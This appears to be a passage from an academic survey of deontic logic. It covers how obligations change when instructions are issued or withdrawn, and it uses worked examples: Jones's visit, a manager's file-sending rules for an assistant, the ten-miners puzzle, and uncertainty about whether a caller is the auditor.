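Even when a broken obligation doesn't contradict the one that replaces it, the two together can have an odd result. Prakken and Sergot named this the pragmatic oddity, and it is why Jones turned up unannounced in the best worlds. The same thing happens with the cottage that has a dog. There ought to be no dog and there ought to be a warning sign, so the best cottage would have a sign and no dog.

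Logicians disagree about where the oddity comes from. Won reports that Saint-Croix and Thomason find "Jones ought to go and not tell them" clearly false even without any conditional obligations. She disagrees, and gives the example of a father who ought to look after his child but won't, and so ought to hire a nanny. "He ought to look after his child and hire a nanny" sounds fine to her, because no rule says that he should not hire a nanny if he looks after the child himself. She therefore attributes the oddity in Jones's case to the rule about what to do if he goes.

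This explains Jones's case well but does not cover every example. "You ought to keep your promise and apologize for breaking it" sounds just as odd even without a rule against apologizing, because the apology only makes sense if the promise has been broken.

### Won's trilemma

Won uses the oddity in an argument against the ranking semantics in general. She sets three requirements for any account of what happens when Jones stays at home:

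1. *Violation.* His duty to go still holds, and he has broken it.
2. *New ought.* It follows that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming.
3. *No tension.* These obligations do not contradict each other or leave him with a difficult choice.

She argues that the ranking semantics can meet any two of these requirements but not all three. The usual version allows Jones to break a duty that still holds, but it lacks factual detachment, so his staying at home does not imply that he ought to keep quiet. If we require the actual world to be one of the best, the new obligation follows, but nobody can break an obligation, because whatever ought to be the case is the case. In a version with factual but not deontic detachment, both obligations would hold and the pragmatic oddity would return.

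Won's solution relies on her distinction between rules, such as "Jones ought to go", and judgments, such as "he ought not to tell them". She gives them separate operators, Oᴿ for rules and Oᴶ for judgments.

A state in her system consists of the worlds that are still open and a *frame*, which assigns a preference ordering to every set of worlds. The rule Oᴿ(x|y) changes the ordering of the y-worlds so that no world without x is at least as good as a world with x. The judgment Oᴶ(x|y) is a test that passes if x holds in all the best y-worlds that are still open. Facts remove open worlds but do not change the frame.

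After the three rules about Jones and the news that he is not going, he stays at home in every open world. The state still accepts the rule that he ought to go, since no fact can remove it. It also accepts the judgment that he ought not to tell his neighbours, because he keeps quiet in the best open worlds. It rejects the judgments "he ought to tell them" and "he ought to go and not tell them". All three requirements are met, and the oddity does not arise, because a rule and a judgment cannot be combined under a single operator.

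Both kinds of detachment are valid in this system, but they only produce judgments about what an agent should do given her rules and the facts, not new rules. This fits the manager's instructions, since the assistant does not gain a fourth instruction by learning that the auditor has asked.

However, Won's system can represent violations but not exceptions. When the assistant sends the file unasked, the rule "do not send" remains and the judgment is "encrypt". But the system cannot accept the rule "send if the auditor asks" alongside the ban. Won's definition orders the worlds where the auditor asks by every rule that covers them, including the ban. No world satisfies both "send" and "do not send", so there is no best world, and the second instruction leads to the absurd state.

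### The cost of two oughts

Willer sets aside the idea that "ought" changes meaning between "Jones ought not to murder Smith" and "if he does, he ought to murder him gently". Part of his aim is to show that the paradoxes can be solved without positing an ambiguity. This is reasonable, because we could remove almost any apparent contradiction by saying that a word has changed its meaning.

Won has some independent evidence for the distinction. The juror who doubts her objectivity can say without contradiction that she ought to serve and that she ought not to serve this time. The distinction also explains why missing the last train cancels "he ought to go" for an ordinary neighbour but not for a firefighter. And in the bookstore example, English has separate words, "normally" and "presumably", for the corresponding difference.

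"Ought" might have a single meaning that takes its standard from the context, as "tall" does for children and buildings, so none of this shows that it has two meanings in the way that "bank" does. Won does not try to rule out a single meaning, and she leaves it to pragmatics to explain how listeners know which "ought" a speaker intends.

This ambiguity is a minor problem in a formal language, since the designer can use two symbols, but it matters again when someone has to translate English into that language. If the manager writes "you ought to send the file", she may be issuing a new instruction or drawing a conclusion from the old ones. If the assistant records a conclusion as a rule, the rule will stay in force after the facts behind it have changed.

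## Issuing and withdrawing instructions as events

When the manager writes "send the file", her message is an event that changes what the assistant ought to do. Default logic and defeasible logic have no operation for such an event, but update systems do. Tomoyuki Yamada's logic of commands can also express "after this instruction, the assistant ought to send the file", which the languages described so far cannot.

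### Commands that remove options

In *Acts of Commanding and Changing Obligations*, Yamada gives the example of a hot office. You can open the window, turn on the air conditioner or ignore the heat. Then your boss commands you to open the window. You can still do any of the three, but only opening the window is now compatible with your obligations. This is so even if you refuse to obey because, as Yamada points out, a refusal that could cancel the command would not be disobedience.

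His models resemble those of standard deontic logic, but each agent has its own links from a world to the worlds permissible for that agent from there. As before, Oφ is true at a world if φ holds in all these worlds. The formula [!φ]ψ means that ψ holds after someone successfully commands the agent to see to it that φ. To evaluate it, we remove all the agent's links to worlds where φ is false, then check whether ψ holds in the new model. The facts and other agents' links stay the same.

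If the manager commands the assistant not to send the file, the links to worlds where she sends it disappear, so [!¬s]O¬s is true. More generally, [!φ]Oφ is valid as long as φ does not mention the agent's own obligations or permissions. Yamada shows why the restriction is needed. Suppose there are three worlds, with one link from world 1 to world 2 and another from world 2 to world 3, and q holds only in world 3. In world 2, q is permissible because of the link to world 3. Now someone commands the agent to make q permissible. Since world 3 has no outgoing links, q is not permissible there, so the command removes the link from world 2 to world 3. As a result, q is no longer permissible in world 2, and because world 1 still links to world 2, it is not obligatory in world 1 that q be permissible.

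*Reduction axioms* translate sentences about what holds after a command into sentences about what holds now. These are the main ones:

- [!φ]p ↔ p, if p is atomic. Commands do not change the facts.
- [!φ]¬ψ ↔ ¬[!φ]ψ.
- [!φ](ψ ∧ χ) ↔ ([!φ]ψ ∧ [!φ]χ).
- [!φ]Oψ ↔ O(φ → [!φ]ψ).

The last axiom holds because the worlds that remain permissible after the command are the previously permissible ones where φ is true. For example, suppose the manager bans sending the file, and we want to know whether the assistant then ought to encrypt it. By the last axiom, [!¬s]Oe is equivalent to O(¬s → [!¬s]e), and by the first axiom this is equivalent to O(¬s → e). The ban therefore creates a duty to encrypt only if it already ought to be that the file is encrypted if it is not sent.

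Repeating such steps eliminates every command from a formula. Yamada uses this to prove that his axioms are complete. The elimination also means that adding commands to the language doesn't let us express anything new, though it makes the effects of a command much easier to state.

The underlying logic has no dyadic operator, so the auditor rule has to be written as the command !(a → s). Together with the ban, this command implies that the auditor ought not to ask, as in standard deontic logic. Yamada acknowledges that his logic inherits such problems. He started with a simple language and suggests that others could add commands to richer ones.

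### Conflicting commands

If φ and ψ do not mention the agent's obligations, commanding φ and then ψ has the same effect as commanding both at once, so [!φ][!ψ]χ is equivalent to [!(φ ∧ ψ)]χ. If the manager writes "do not send the file" and later "send it", she has in effect demanded both, so no permissible worlds remain and everything is obligatory. Yamada calls this an obligational dead end, and because of it he cannot add axiom D to the logic.

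The order of the two messages makes no difference here, so a manager who changes her mind leaves the assistant with a conflict that further commands cannot resolve, because they can only remove more links. In van der Torre and Tan's ranked system, the later instruction overrides the earlier one.

Yamada considers a precondition that would allow a command only if what it demands is possible. This would rule out "send it and do not send it" as a single command. But the manager's ban on sending the file does not make sending it impossible, so she could still give the two commands separately.

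*Logical Dynamics of Commands and Obligations* handles commands from different people better, by giving each pair of agent and authority its own set of links. In Yamada's example, your boss tells you to attend a conference in São Paulo and your political guru tells you to join a demonstration in Tokyo on the same day. You have one obligation with respect to your boss and another with respect to your guru, and you face a dilemma because you cannot fulfil both. But some worlds are still permissible with respect to each authority, so you are not at a dead end, where everything would be obligatory.

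If the director bans sending the file and the manager says "send it", the assistant ought to keep it as far as the director is concerned and send it as far as the manager is concerned. The logic doesn't determine whom the assistant should obey, because it doesn't rank authorities. Ju and Liu's system does, but neither system resolves the conflict when the same manager contradicts herself.

This language also makes it hard to express *why* you cannot obey both your boss and your guru. Let p mean that you attend the conference and q that you join the demonstration. Yamada first tries ¬◇(p ∧ q), "p and q are not jointly possible", but then objects that you could do both with a fast enough means of transport. He settles for ¬(p ∧ q), which means only that you do not do both. This seems too weak, because it is also true of someone who could easily do both but chooses not to. We need a notion of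 what the agent can do in her present circumstances, like the one Carmo and Jones used in the Jones example.

### What a new permission permits

A command removes permissible worlds, so one would expect a permission to add some. In Yamada's logic, a command can never make its own content newly permissible, because [!φ]Pφ implies Pφ. Yamada discusses an apparent counterexample, in which a soldier may not fire until his captain gives the order. The order seems to make firing permissible as well as obligatory. Yamada replies that the soldier was only forbidden to fire *without* an order, so some worlds where he fires were already permissible.

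This reply works for the soldier, whose standing rules already provide for the captain's order. It does not work for a manager who has outright banned sending the file and now writes "you may send it". In her case we have to add links, and it is unclear which ones.

In 1979, David Lewis asked which worlds become permissible when someone grants a permission. In his example, a master has ordered his slave to carry rocks every day of the week, but on Thursday he says that the slave may do no work on Friday. Some worlds where the slave rests on Friday must now become permissible, but surely not all of them, since in some he also rests on Saturday or burns the house down. If we add only one world, he must spend his day off in one exact way. If we add the worlds most similar to those already permissible, he could be allowed to lift weights for fun on Friday but not to stay in bed, because lifting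 weights is more like carrying rocks. Commands do not raise this problem, because it is clear which worlds they rule out.

If we rank all the worlds, including the forbidden ones, we can add to the permitted worlds the best ones where the slave rests on Friday. In those worlds, he carries rocks on Saturday and leaves the house alone. But the ranking has to change too, because resting on Friday is no longer a fault. We then need to know how a permission changes a ranking, which is much the same problem.

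In a logic by Pucella and Weissman, which Yamada mentions as related work, a policy is a set of permitted transitions between states. An update can delete transitions or add them, so it can grant new permissions, but it has to specify which transitions to add.

Defeasible deontic logic offers a more practical answer. If a rule permitting someone not to carry rocks on Friday is superior to the rule requiring it, the permission blocks the duty for that day. It does not affect the rule against burning the house down, because the two do not contradict each other. This solution works only if we write the original order as a separate duty for each day. If we write it as a single duty to carry rocks all week, we have to block all of it or none of it.

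Broersen and colleagues describe a "dynamic" permission, which limits what anyone can forbid in the future, much as a constitutional right does. If the manager's "you may give the auditor whatever she asks for" is a dynamic permission, a general ban that the manager issues next week does not apply to the auditor.

### Why a state cannot take an instruction back

Withdrawing an instruction raises the same difficulty as giving a permission, and an update system cannot handle a withdrawal without a record of earlier messages.

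Suppose the manager writes "do not send the file" on Monday and withdraws that message on Wednesday. The ban should then disappear. But if she also wrote the same thing on Tuesday, at the lawyers' request, the ban should remain, because Tuesday's message still supports it.

In Yamada's logic, repeating a command has no effect, because [!¬s][!¬s]χ is equivalent to [!(¬s ∧ ¬s)]χ and therefore to [!¬s]χ. In van der Torre and Tan's systems, a state that accepts an instruction doesn't change when someone repeats it. So on Tuesday evening the assistant is in the same state in both versions of the story. Any operation on that state will have the same result in both, and that result will be wrong in one of them.

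Yamada's states also fail to distinguish a manager who gives two instructions, "do not send the file" and "encrypt it", from one who gives the single instruction "do not send the file, and encrypt it". If the manager then tells the assistant to ignore every instruction that mentioned sending, the duty to encrypt should survive in the first case but not in the second. This problem remains even if a withdrawal normally means "ignore everything I have said about sending the file", which would make it irrelevant how often she said it.

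The obvious remedy is to keep a list of the messages, cross out the one the manager has withdrawn, and recompute the state from the rest. This makes the update system similar to a defeasible system.

Yamada also worked on withdrawal, but for a different kind of speech act. His slides *Scorekeeping and Dynamic Logics of Speech Acts* list the withdrawal of assertions and concessions among the variations on his logic.

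### Orderings that keep their reasons

Van Benthem, Grossi and Liu (2014), in *Priority Structures in Deontic Logic*, derive an ordering of worlds from a *priority graph*, which records the norms as a set of propositions with an order of importance among them. World v is at least as good as world w if, for every proposition in the graph that w satisfies and v does not, v satisfies a more important proposition that w violates. Obligations depend on the best worlds in this ordering, as in the dyadic logic.

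For the file example, we can put a → s (the auditor rule) at the top of the graph, with ¬s (the ban) and s → e (the encryption rule) below it. This gives the same ordering as giving the auditor rule priority in Willer's system, so once the auditor has asked, the assistant ought to send the file encrypted. If the manager then withdraws the auditor rule, we delete a → s from the graph and recompute the ordering. In the best worlds where the auditor has asked, the assistant now keeps the file, which is the right result for the fourth change in the example.

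The graph can also represent a change of mind. If the manager writes "send it", we can add s above everything else. If she withdraws the instruction, we delete s, which restores the earlier ordering exactly.

The ordering alone does not determine the result of withdrawing an instruction. Suppose one manager has said "encrypt the file" and "log the transfer", and another has said both of these and also "encrypt the file and log the transfer". If none of the instructions has priority, the managers' graphs produce the same ordering, because any world that satisfies the two separate instructions also satisfies the combined one. Now both managers withdraw "encrypt the file". Encryption no longer makes any difference for the first manager, but for the second, an encrypted and logged transfer is still better than one that is only logged, so the two orderings now differ.

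A graph that contains only propositions also stores a repeated ban just once. Handling Monday's and Tuesday's messages requires labelling each proposition with the message it came from.

*Priority Structures in Deontic Logic* distinguishes changes in obligation caused by new information from those caused by a normative event. In the file example, the auditor's request removes worlds without changing the graph, whereas issuing or withdrawing an instruction changes the graph.

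The same machinery can represent an agent's preferences. Van Benthem and Liu, in *Deontic Logic and Changing Preferences*, present two versions of logics of preference change, one with only a "betterness" relation between worlds and one with priority graphs. They also showed that Yamada's command operator is a special case of the upgrades in their earlier work on preference. Yamada accepts this as a formal point but thinks that commands and preferences are different. His *Logical dynamics of some speech acts that affect obligations and preferences* (2008) combines both kinds of update in one logic to keep them distinct. The distinction seems right, because an assistant who would rather keep the file still acquires a duty to send it when the manager tells her to.

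### Choosing which norm to remove

In default logic and defeasible logic, we can also withdraw the auditor rule by deleting it, so that no rule conflicts with the ban. Because these systems name each rule, they can store Monday's and Tuesday's bans as two separate rules.

Deletion is easy because the manager has said which instruction she is withdrawing. But she might name a consequence instead. Suppose there are three norms:

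1. Log every transfer.
2. If you log a transfer, notify the director.
3. If you notify the director, wait a day before sending anything.

The assistant concludes that every transfer has to wait a day. The manager finds this absurd and writes "transfers no longer have to wait a day". The delay follows only from the three norms together, so removing any one of them would end it, and there is no obvious one to delete.

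Removing a norm or one of its consequences from a body of norms is called *derogation*. The classic study is Alchourrón and Makinson's *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (1981). Broersen and colleagues credit them with the first work on how a legal code changes. The natural aim is to keep as many norms as possible. In this example, there are three largest sets that do not require the delay: norms 1 and 2, norms 1 and 3, and norms 2 and 3. A cautious assistant might keep only the norms common to all three sets, but there are none, so she would give up every norm to remove one consequence.

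Alchourrón and Makinson instead use a partial ordering of the norms. If norm 3 ranks lowest, the assistant should delete it. If norms 2 and 3 rank equally low and norm 1 ranks above them, she should keep norm 1 and can delete either of the other two or, to be safe, both.

This work led to a general theory of belief change, which Alchourrón and Makinson published with Peter Gärdenfors in 1985 and which is known as AGM after their initials. In AGM, an agent who comes to believe p first gives up enough beliefs to stop believing ¬p, and then adds p. The success postulate requires her to accept any new information. Broersen and colleagues note that critics have found this unreasonable for beliefs, since we do not believe everything we hear, but it makes good sense for a norm that someone wants to put into force.

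### Revising conditional norms

AGM deals with sets of sentences, while most of the manager's instructions are conditional. Makinson and van der Torre's *input/output logic*, introduced in 2000, represents a norm as a pair (x, y), meaning "if x, then y is obligatory". A pair is neither true nor false. The input is a set of facts, and the output is a set of obligations. In the simplest version, we collect the y of every pair whose x follows from the facts, then add everything that follows logically from the collection.

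The three instructions about the file become (⊤, ¬s), (a, s) and (s, e). If the assistant sends the file without a request, the input is s and the output contains ¬s and e, so she ought not to have sent it and she ought to encrypt it. This logic does not return facts as obligations, so the output does not contain s, and Fuhrmann's problem with Horty's theory does not arise. If the auditor asks for the file, the output contains both s and ¬s. A later version handles such conflicts by taking the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent, and a priority ordering can then decide between them.

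Now suppose the manager has issued only the ban and wants to add the auditor rule, (a, s). Under the AGM recipe, we first remove (a, ¬s), "if the auditor asks, do not send the file", because it follows from the ban. If we treat the ban as a single item, we have to delete the ban itself. But if we work with everything that follows from the ban, we can keep (¬a, ¬s), "if the auditor does not ask, do not send the file". Adding (a, s) then gives a consistent set of norms. Broersen and colleagues mention, as a difference between norms and beliefs, that when a new norm arrives we may be able to restore coherence by *modifying* an old norm without retracting it.

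The modified ban is the one we wrote by hand for Willer's ordering source. It works well until the manager withdraws the auditor rule. If we delete (a, s), only (¬a, ¬s) is left, so when the auditor asks, the assistant has no duty either way. Yet the manager would surely expect her original ban to apply again in full.

We could try to repair the ban by putting (a, ¬s) back. The assistant then has one norm that forbids sending the file if the auditor asks and another that forbids it if the auditor does not. But in the simplest version of input/output logic, neither norm applies until the assistant knows whether the auditor has asked, so the assistant still has no unconditional duty not to send the file. To recover that duty, we need a stronger version that allows reasoning by cases.

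A system that leaves the ban unchanged and gives the auditor rule priority over it has neither problem. Once the auditor rule is withdrawn, nothing defeats the ban. This is a good reason not to rewrite old norms whenever a new one is issued, at least if someone may later want to withdraw the new one.

### Abrogation and annulment

Deleting a rule and recomputing gives the right answer about what to do next, but it can give the wrong answer about the past. Suppose the auditor asks for the file on Monday and the assistant sends it. On Tuesday the manager withdraws the auditor rule. On Wednesday someone checks whether the assistant has followed her instructions. The only rules left are the ban and the encryption rule, so defeasible deontic logic now implies that the assistant ought not to have sent the file. The check reports a violation, although she did exactly what Monday's rules required.

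In their work on legal change, Governatori and Rotolo distinguish two ways of removing a norm. *Abrogation* ends a norm from a certain date and leaves its earlier effects in place. *Annulment* removes a norm as if it had never been valid, and usually cancels its past effects too. Deleting a rule and recomputing amounts to annulling it, even when the manager only meant to end it from then on.

In an article from 2010, they first tried to represent both operations in defeasible logic with methods from belief revision, and concluded that these methods were inadequate. Their own solution uses two timelines. One is internal to a version of the legal system and records when its rules apply. The other records how the system changes from one version to the next. So to ask whether the assistant did anything wrong on Monday, we have to say which version of the rules we mean.

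| Version of the rules | Did she break a rule on Monday? |
|---|---|
| Monday's | No |
| Wednesday's, after abrogation | No |
| Wednesday's, after annulment | Yes |

Abrogation leaves the auditor rule in Wednesday's version with an end date, while annulment removes it entirely. Even after annulment, it would be unfair to blame the assistant, who could not have known on Monday that the rule would later be annulled.

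Abrogation is less clear-cut if the auditor asked for the file on Monday and the manager withdraws the rule before the assistant has sent it. The assistant's duty to send it should presumably lapse. But when a parliament abolishes a tax, people normally still owe unpaid tax from earlier years. Both withdrawals leave the norm's past effects in place, but they differ in whether an unfulfilled duty counts as one of those effects. Whoever writes the rule has to specify whether the duties it creates continue after it is withdrawn.

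New instructions can cause a similar problem. Yamada's update removes links throughout the model. He notes that if the worlds represent successive stages in time, a command would also remove links at earlier stages. The ban would then apply retroactively to the days before the manager issued it. In a footnote he mentions a variant that removes only the links from the world where someone gives the command. This would prevent retroactive commands, but the ban would no longer be in force at the next stage.

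## Deciding when the facts or the instructions are uncertain

In the last of the five changes, the assistant cannot tell whether the person asking for the confidential file is the auditor. She needs to know how sure she must be before sending it. Philosophers have studied a similar problem, in which acting well means choosing an option that nobody who knew all the facts would choose.

### Ten miners and two shafts

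In *Ifs and Oughts*, Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) discuss a case from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Flood water is rising, and there are enough sandbags to block one shaft. If the rescuers block the miners' shaft, everyone survives, but if they block the other one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner drowns.

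| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if they are in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But it also seems true that they ought to block A if the miners are in A, and B if the miners are in B. The miners are in one of the two shafts, so by factual detachment the rescuers ought to block that shaft. This contradicts the original conclusion.

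A shorter argument is even stranger. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. It is not the case that the rescuers ought to block A. So the miners are not in A. But the rescuers obviously cannot work out where the miners are this way.

The ranking semantics cannot make all of these judgments true. If we rank worlds by the number of lives saved, the rescuers block the right shaft in all the best worlds, so they ought to block one shaft or the other. Suppose instead that only worlds where they block neither are at the top, and that in one of these the miners are in A, say. That world is still among the best when we consider only worlds with the miners in A, so "if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A" is false. The same argument applies to any fixed ranking, including one that comes from a set of propositions, like Willer's original ordering source.

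Kolodny and MacFarlane object to the view that "ought" has two senses, one relative to all the facts and one relative to what the rescuers know, because it fails to make sense of advice. An adviser who knows that the miners are in A can disagree with the rescuers by saying "No, you ought to block A", but if she were using "ought" in a different sense from theirs, she would only be changing the subject. Two senses would also be too few. Suppose another adviser doesn't know where the miners are, but knows that the water will behave unexpectedly, so that blocking A guarantees nine survivors and either alternative risks all ten lives. He too can say "you ought to block A", although blocking A is not the best choice given all the facts or given what the rescuers know.

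### What the two solutions give up

Kolodny and MacFarlane keep a single "ought" and evaluate it relative to a world and an information state. The rescuers ought to do something if they do it in all the best worlds for that state, and the ranking of worlds can change with the state. A world where they block neither shaft is among the best while the miners' location is unknown, but not once the rescuers learn that the miners are in A. A conditional is true if its main clause is true after we narrow the information state to worlds where the if-clause holds.

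This makes both conditionals and "block neither" true, but factual detachment is no longer valid. The miners may be in A while the rescuers' information is compatible with their being in either shaft. In that case "if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A" and "the miners are in A" are both true, but "the rescuers ought to block A" is false.

Kolodny and MacFarlane deny that this basic rule, which logicians call modus ponens, is always valid, but they point out that it still works when the premises are *known*, because then the information state does not change. It also works under a mere supposition if the conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's information. For example, if the miners have a jackhammer when they are in shaft A and a blowtorch when they are in shaft B, we can conclude that they have one or the other. But we can't suppose that the miners are in A, derive a duty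 to block A, and use that duty in the rest of the argument. Conditional proof also needs restrictions. Otherwise "the rescuers ought to block neither" would imply "if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block neither".

Willer keeps both kinds of detachment, since the rescuers ought to block A once they learn that the miners are there. He gives up proof by cases instead. The rescuers would have a duty to block A after learning that the miners are in A, and a duty to block B after learning that they are in B, but they have neither duty while they know only that the miners are in one or the other.

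Ordinary reasoning with "must" also gives a reason to restrict proof by cases. In an example from Kolodny and MacFarlane, the murder must have happened in the morning if the butler did it, and in the evening if the nephew did. We know that one of them did it, but it doesn't follow that either the murder must have happened in the morning or it must have happened in the evening, since for all we know it could have happened at either time.

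The two theories agree on what the rescuers ought to do before and after they learn where the miners are. They disagree about whether a valid argument has to preserve truth or acceptance. According to Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, Kolodny and MacFarlane demand that "ought" be relative to information and that modus ponens fail for it. The miners example supports the first demand much better than the second. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, argues that a solution doesn't have to reject modus ponens. Charlow (2013), in *What we know and what to do*, calls the rejection orthogonal to the puzzle and proves that the puzzle arises for a variety of sophisticated analyses of conditionals.

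Accounts also differ on what an if-clause should change. On Kolodny and MacFarlane's account, it removes worlds, and the ranking changes as a result. This makes "if they block A, they ought to block A" trivially true, as it is in the older ranking semantics. Carr, in *The If P, Ought P Problem*, therefore lets the two roles that information plays in "ought" vary independently.

### How likely and how bad

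To get "block neither" from his semantics, Willer puts conditions on information into the ordering source:

- Block A exactly when the miners must be in A.
- Block B exactly when the miners must be in B.
- Block neither exactly when they might be in A and might be in B.

These conditions give the right answer for the original case, but they don't depend on how many lives are at stake or how likely the miners are to be in each shaft. If blocking neither shaft saved only four miners, Willer's source would still recommend it, though blocking either shaft would save five on average. It would also recommend blocking neither if the miners were almost certainly in A but might be in B.

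Let p be the probability that the miners are in A. Blocking A saves 10p miners on average, blocking B saves 10(1 − p), and blocking neither saves 9. Blocking A is therefore better than blocking neither only when p is above 0.9, and blocking B is better only when p is below 0.1. The conditional "if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A" corresponds to setting p to 1.

A ranking of outcomes is not enough for this calculation, even with probabilities added. Kolodny and MacFarlane, who credit the point to Allan Gibbard, illustrate it with a driver at a blind intersection. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through would probably turn out best, but the driver ought to slow down. If the hazard were a mud puddle, she might reasonably speed through because the possible loss would be much smaller, although the order of the outcomes and their probabilities could be exactly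 the same.

We can still keep the idea that "ought" concerns the best worlds. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests giving each world the expected value of the act the agent performs in it. At even odds, a world where the rescuers block A and save everyone has value 5, the expected value of blocking A. Every world where they block neither has value 9, so these worlds are the best. If the rescuers learn that the miners are in A, the worlds where they block A rise to 10.

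### Deontic Action Model Logic

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) builds expected values into a dynamic logic called Deontic Action Model Logic. A model in this logic contains possible worlds, relations that connect the worlds an agent cannot tell apart, and a number for each world that measures how desirable it is. A separate *action model* lists the choices open to one agent. Each action has a precondition that selects the worlds compatible with performing it.

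We evaluate an action by keeping the worlds that satisfy its precondition and averaging the desirability of those the agent cannot tell apart. The formula O(α|φ) is true if φ holds after action α and no available action has a higher average than α.

For the miners case, Cignarale uses six worlds, one for each combination of a shaft and a number of survivors (ten, nine or none). The precondition for blocking A selects the world where the miners are in A and all survive and the world where they are in B and all drown. These average 5 survivors, as do the two worlds for blocking B. Blocking neither leaves two worlds with nine survivors each, which gives a higher average of 9, so the agent ought to block neither.

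Unlike the dyadic operator it resembles, O(α|φ) does not treat φ as a supposition. Under one of the axioms, for an atomic fact p, O(α|p) holds exactly when p is true, α is possible and α has the highest average on the agent's *current* information. So O(block A|the miners are in A) is false while the rescuers don't know where the miners are, even if the miners are in A. To express the conditional that caused the puzzle, we have to update the model with the information that the miners are in A and then evaluate the actions again.

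Cignarale's completeness proof uses reduction axioms, as Yamada's does for commands. They replace each formula that contains O with one that doesn't, using special atoms that say which actions have the highest average. The axiom for negation has a mistake as printed:

O(α|¬φ) ↔ pre(α) ∧ ¬O(α|φ)

Here pre(α) is the precondition of α. Let α be blocking A and φ be "the miners are in B". Blocking A does not have the highest average, so both O formulas are false. But in a world that satisfies the precondition, the right-hand side is true and the left-hand side false. We can fix this by adding to the right-hand side the requirement that α has the highest average.

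The rule has an odd consequence when actions tie. If the rescuers had to block one of the shafts, blocking A and blocking B would both average 5, and they would have a duty to do each. Cignarale accepts this, because deontic logics often allow conflicting obligations. But the rescuers can choose either shaft and only have a duty to block one, so their duties don't conflict.

He also treats all worlds the agent cannot tell apart as equally likely and leaves explicit probabilities to future work. We can represent uneven odds by duplicating worlds. With nineteen copies of each world where the miners are in A and one of each world where they are in B, blocking A averages 9.5, so the rescuers ought to block A.

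Another of Cignarale's examples concerns a duty to inform. Alice has to choose between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works, unless the patient has an allergy, in which case it never does. The second works 40% of the time with or without the allergy. Alice doesn't know that the patient has the allergy, so given her information the first drug's average success rate is 50%, and she ought to give it. If her colleague Bethany tells her about the allergy, that rate drops to 0 and she ought to give the second drug.

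Bethany knows about the allergy, and Cignarale concludes that she ought to tell Alice. However, her two options tie on his definitions, because she doesn't know which drug Alice will give and so averages 0 and 40 whether she speaks up or stays silent. Only the requirement in his formula that Alice know about the allergy separates the two choices. To explain why Bethany ought to speak up, the logic would have to take into account that Alice will choose better if she is informed.

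### When "unknown" counts as "absent"

The rule-based systems don't use probabilities to handle uncertainty about who is calling. In both defeasible deontic logic and Horty's theory, the auditor rule applies only if "the auditor is asking" is among the facts. The assistant therefore ought to withhold the file whether the caller is certainly an impostor or very probably the auditor.

The assistant could instead work out what follows from each possibility separately. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) derives obligations relative to the factual assumptions it is given. If she assumes that the caller is the auditor, she ought to send the file, and if she assumes the caller is an impostor, she ought to keep it. Like the rescuers with their two conditionals, she still doesn't know which obligation applies.

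Engesser and Ciabattoni's *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) provides a way to specify whether a rule applies when its condition is uncertain. Their example is an autonomous car that should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, unless there is a cyclist on that side. The ban on moving right can apply if the car *believes* there is a cyclist, or if it *cannot rule out* a cyclist. When the car has no belief either way, only the second version forbids moving right. The manager could likewise tell the assistant to withhold the file unless she believes that the caller is the auditor, or to send it unless she can rule that out.

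When norms conflict, the agent gives each a weight and picks the action whose violations have the lowest total weight in the worst case. If failing to move right has weight 1 and moving into a cyclist's path has weight 2, a car that doesn't know whether there is a cyclist stays where it is. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging because the possibilities need not be equally likely. That is a good objection to a plain average but not to one weighted by probability.

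If the agent's beliefs are true and each norm's condition concerns only those beliefs, the best decision given the beliefs is provably also the best given the actual facts. This guarantee is limited because the norms that determine what is best depend on what the agent believes. In the paper's example, an emergency vehicle is approaching and the car cannot rule out a cyclist, though there is none. Staying put counts as objectively best only because the norm now forbids moving right whenever the car is unsure, even though moving would still have been better for the emergency vehicle.

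### Is the caller the auditor?

Suppose that sending the file to an impostor does 10 units of harm and withholding it from the real auditor does 2. Let p be the probability that the caller is the auditor. Sending has an expected harm of 10(1 − p), and withholding has an expected harm of 2p. Sending is better when 10(1 − p) < 2p, or when p is above 5/6 (about 83%).

| Probability that the caller is the auditor | Expected cost of sending | Expected cost of withholding | Better choice |
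|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | Withhold |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | Withhold |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | Send |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 1.98 | Send |

Under Engesser and Ciabattoni's worst-case rule, with these penalties as weights, the assistant compares 10 with 2 and withholds the file in every row, and would do so until it could rule out an impostor completely. This may be right for a secret that could get people killed if it leaked, but then the manager should set the penalty for sending it to an impostor far above 10.

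A rule-based system could get the same answers as the table if the assistant added "the auditor is asking" to her facts once its probability passed 5/6. But the right threshold depends on the rule. Suppose she also has to log any request from the auditor, with a loss of 1 for a needless entry and 9 for a missing one. She should then log the request when p is above 0.1. At even odds she should log it and withhold the file, so her facts would have to include "the auditor is asking" when she applies the logging rule but not when she applies the rule about the file.

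In practice the assistant would probably check who is calling. If checking lowers the value of the outcome by 1 and always reveals the caller's identity, it is better than withholding when p is above 0.5 and better than sending when p is below 0.9. Like blocking neither shaft, checking is never the best choice for someone who already knows the facts. The manager's rules cover what to do if the caller is the auditor and what to do otherwise, so the assistant can't derive a duty to check from them unless someone adds a rule requiring it.

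### Doubts about the instructions

The assistant may instead be unsure about the norms. She may be certain that the caller is the auditor but not know whether the manager has withdrawn the auditor rule. Or she may know that the rule is in force but not whether "the auditor" includes a consultant the auditor has hired.

Several of the systems cannot directly represent doubt about which of two conflicting instructions is in force. In default logic, two conflicting rules can produce two extensions, but this can happen when both rules are in force, which is different from not knowing which one is. In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, "send it" and "do not send it" together imply everything, so a state cannot record that exactly one of them is in force.

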